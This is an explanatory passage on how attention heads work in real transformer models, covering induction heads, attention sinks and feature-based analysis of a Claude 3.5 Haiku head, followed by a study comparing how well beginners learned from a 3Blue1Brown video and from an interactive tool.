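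A survey by Tan and colleagues compared 11 of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as of September 2026. The designs varied widely, but looking up individual tokens continued to have a role. That complicates Sanderson's emphasis on parallelism. Linear attention can also train in parallel and uses less memory, so if parallelism explained most of attention's success, developers would have little reason to keep using token lookup. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the models also differ in size, data and training, and Tan and colleagues do not attribute their quality to any one attention design.

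## Attention heads in real models, and what viewers come away understanding

Newer attention designs change how a model stores and retrieves information, but they don't determine what any particular trained head does with it. The video's adjective-seeking head was an invented example, and Sanderson and Sun suggest that even its query matrix might do something else for words that aren't nouns. Researchers have since found a real head with several unrelated functions, others with one recognisable job, and many that do almost nothing most of the time.

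### Two circuits in every head

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began with transformers small enough to analyze piece by piece, with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. They split each head into two circuits, each using two of the video's four matrices.

The query-key circuit determines the attention pattern. Its two matrices only ever act together, because the score before scaling is

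$$\vec{Q}_i \cdot \vec{K}_j = \vec{E}_i^{\,T}\,(W_Q^T W_K)\,\vec{E}_j$$

Doubling every query and halving every key would leave all the scores unchanged, so neither a query nor a key has a fixed meaning by itself. Sanderson's analogy, in which a noun asks a question and an adjective answers it, makes sense only for the query and key together.

The output-value circuit determines what information the head moves. It is the product of the video's "value up" and "value down" matrices, $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$. A token's contribution depends on its own embedding and not on the word that receives it. If "creature" and "roamed" both gave "fluffy" a weight of 0.46, they would receive the same vector from it.

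Elhage and colleagues found many errors that this separation caused in the one-layer models. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". In both cases it moves the same information from "keep", which raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

Most heads in the one-layer models copied, meaning they tended to make the tokens they attended to more likely to come next. By the researchers' measure, 10 of 12 heads in one model did this. In slightly larger models, the researchers often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with choosing pronouns and verb forms. These are the real heads that most resemble Sanderson's invented one, since they also move a grammatical property from one word to another.

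### Induction heads

The two-layer models contained a more powerful kind of copying. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Take a text with "Aunt Sally" near the start and a second "Aunt" at the end. The model predicts "Sally" in two steps:

1. In the first layer, a head at "Sally" attends to the token just before it. It adds a record to the embedding of "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt".
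2. In the second layer, the final "Aunt" has a query that matches keys with this record. It attends to "Sally", and the output-value circuit copies "Sally" into the prediction.

The steps need separate layers because heads in the same layer can't use each other's output. For the key of "Sally" to encode that "Aunt" came before it, an earlier layer must have already added that information to the token's embedding.

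Sanderson's single-head example can't show how an induction head works, because its keys come directly from the word embeddings, while an induction head's keys depend on the output of a head in an earlier layer. The video explains that blocks feed into one another, but it presents this as embeddings gradually taking in more meaning, whereas with an induction head the first layer changes where the second layer attends.

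Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also report many induction heads in large models, built from the same two steps. They caution that this approach could explain only a small part of a large model, partly because they had made much less progress with MLPs.

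If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, an induction head has nothing to copy, so it puts its attention weight on the first token and adds almost nothing to the prediction.

### Why so much weight goes to the first token

Many other heads do the same. Researchers call a token that attracts this much weight an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token at least 80% of their weight on average. Such heads made up 46% of the total in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. The first token was usually a marker for the start of the text, with no meaning of its own. In a grid like the video's, most of these heads would have one row of large dots along the top and little elsewhere.

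This happens partly because a head's weights must add up to a fixed total, even when no token is relevant. The first token's value vector is small, so putting weight on it has little effect on the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, a 2024 study, found that the first token's key vector is also small but points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which is enough to give it a high score.

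Barbero and colleagues show this in a head from Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it and moves a large value. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value in the example, so the embedding changes very little.

Masking helps explain why the sink is the first token. Every later token can attend to it, but its own embedding never takes in information from the rest of the text, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out.

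Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and over many layers this can make the embeddings too similar to tell apart. Putting attention weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero slows this mixing. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the other embeddings without the start marker.

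Removing the marker in that experiment can also harm the model in other ways. In small models that had always seen a start marker in training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56, so some of the extra spread in Gemma could have come from the model no longer working properly. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context windows. Sinks barely formed with a window of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones. The theory predicts this result, but other explanations could predict it too.

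A head with a sink isn't always idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image transformers. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting those vectors to zero made little difference. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and added much the same vector to many tokens, so removing their contribution mattered. The two kinds had similar-looking attention patterns. Image transformers don't use masking, so the split may be different in language models.

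Designers can also give each head a gate that lets it output nothing. The head then doesn't need a harmless place to put its attention weight, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). In Fesser and colleagues' tests, gates eliminated the detectable do-nothing sinks but increased the number of sinks that spread shared information.

### From whole heads to features

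Sanderson and Sun's guess about the query matrix fits a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes three unrelated behaviours in this head. The model splits 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. In long words, it also attends from a later token to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Finally, it attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model keep track of line width. Earlier researchers had studied only this last behaviour and named the head after it.

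The head's behaviour looks simple but has an unexpected boundary. It attends strongly within years from 1000 to 1986 but not within later ones, which the researchers discovered only by trying each year in the same sentence.

If a head can have several jobs, it helps to explain one attention score at a time. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with features. These are directions in the embedding space that a separate network learns to pick out, and that researchers label by the text that activates them. Each embedding is then roughly a sum of features, so the score breaks down into contributions from pairs:

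$$\vec{Q}_i \cdot \vec{K}_j \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \left(\vec{f}_m^{\,T}\, W_Q^T W_K\, \vec{f}_n\right)$$

Here $\vec{f}_m$ and $\vec{f}_n$ are features, $a_m$ is the strength of $\vec{f}_m$ in the token that attends, and $b_n$ is the strength of $\vec{f}_n$ in the token it attends to. The full sum also has terms for what the features do not capture.

In this work's "Aunt Sally" example, Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads gave high scores to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunt names instead. In the first step, the heads matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", which is more specific than attending to the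 previous token.

Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later ones compensate. If so, a group of heads shares the job, and switching off any one of them could wrongly suggest that it did nothing. The method also explains attention scores before softmax, so it doesn't fully explain why one token got more attention than the others.

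Induction can match features as well as exact words. In a poem, one of Haiku's heads attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the words share a vowel sound. It then copied the line break, as a simpler induction head would copy a word.

Another head was much harder to interpret. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one did not. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In ordinary text, though, the head sometimes attended to words that seemed unrelated to places. In a passage about Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the embedding of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

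Nobody could have worked that out from the attention pattern, which shows how much weight a token gets but not what its embedding contains by then. The pattern also doesn't show the size of the value vector, so a token with a large weight may add almost nothing to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector. To find out what a head does, researchers still need to change its inputs or outputs and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted.

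Newer methods make the query-key side easier to examine. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small groups of interpretable directions within it, such as directions for categories of things. Researchers at Fudan University have added interpretable attention to a public tool for tracing computations in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. The tool is available online through Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Luger and colleagues say that splitting a whole attention layer into units with one clear job each is still an open problem.

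### A learning experiment with 90 beginners

The best evidence on what people learn from 3Blue1Brown's transformer videos comes from *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They built an interactive tool of the same name, which runs the small language model GPT-2 in a web browser. Users can type in their own text, inspect each step of the calculation and see how the predictions change.

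The researchers recruited adults online who wanted to learn how text-generating AI works but knew little about it. They randomly assigned each person to the tool, a popular illustrated blog post on GPT-2, or 3Blue1Brown's transformer series with the less relevant parts cut. Participants had up to 45 minutes with the material and then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without access to it. The final sample was 90 people.

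The tool group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven. This was significantly better than both the video group and the blog group (p = 0.021 for each comparison). Gaps at least this large would be unlikely if the tool had no advantage, but a p-value doesn't measure how big the advantage was.

Video viewers nevertheless rated their own understanding about as high as tool users did. One viewer chose 4 out of 5 but admitted they couldn't remember the details when the quiz came. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation can create a feeling of understanding that fades once the video ends. Several viewers asked for quizzes or activities during the video.

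Two questions covered attention, one on what queries, keys and values do and the other on why a model uses several heads. On these, the tool's advantage over the video was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The advantage was clearer on the overall structure of a transformer (p = 0.026). With about 30 people per group and two questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference on attention, so the result doesn't show that the video taught it as well as the tool did.

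The statistical tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The p-value for the overall result would be about 0.04, still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the one for attention would be about 0.11.

The tool's makers ran the study themselves. Three instructors, two of them co-authors of the paper, chose the learning objectives and helped review the quiz. Participants took no test beforehand, so the researchers relied on random assignment and participants' self-rated knowledge of mathematics and AI. They also excluded 38 of the 128 participants, mostly after checking how they had used their assigned material. Such exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable if the materials put off different kinds of people.

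The study provides even less evidence about the attention video in particular. The paper's link for the series goes to chapter 5, and the trimmed material took about 30 minutes. Chapter 6 alone lasts 26 minutes, and the material also had to cover embeddings, MLPs and how a model picks the next word, so viewers can have seen at most part of the chapter. The quiz left out mathematical detail by design, and such detail makes up much of chapter 6. Viewers also took the quiz straight after the lesson, so it couldn't measure what they remembered a week later.

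### Influence on students of interpretability

The video may also have led students to think of attention heads as things they could investigate. Sanderson credits interpretability research by Elhage and colleagues for the way he presents the value matrices, and the text version recommends anything by Chris Olah, a co-author of that work. McCormick notes more generally that insights from interpretability have reached popular transformer tutorials. Viewers therefore learn to see each head as adding its own separate change to an embedding, as researchers do when they study how models work internally.

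But the evidence that this changed how students think is weak. Willison's praise and the video's place in Jonathan Shock's course show that experienced people thought it worth recommending, but not what their readers or students learned from it. People who go on to interpretability research also learn about attention heads in other ways. ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, has students code a small transformer, and Elhage and colleagues made videos to accompany their paper. It would be hard to isolate the video's effect without comparing students who had watched it with similar students who had not. Cho and colleagues made roughly that kind of comparison, but none of their quiz questions asked what a trained head does or how a researcher might find out.
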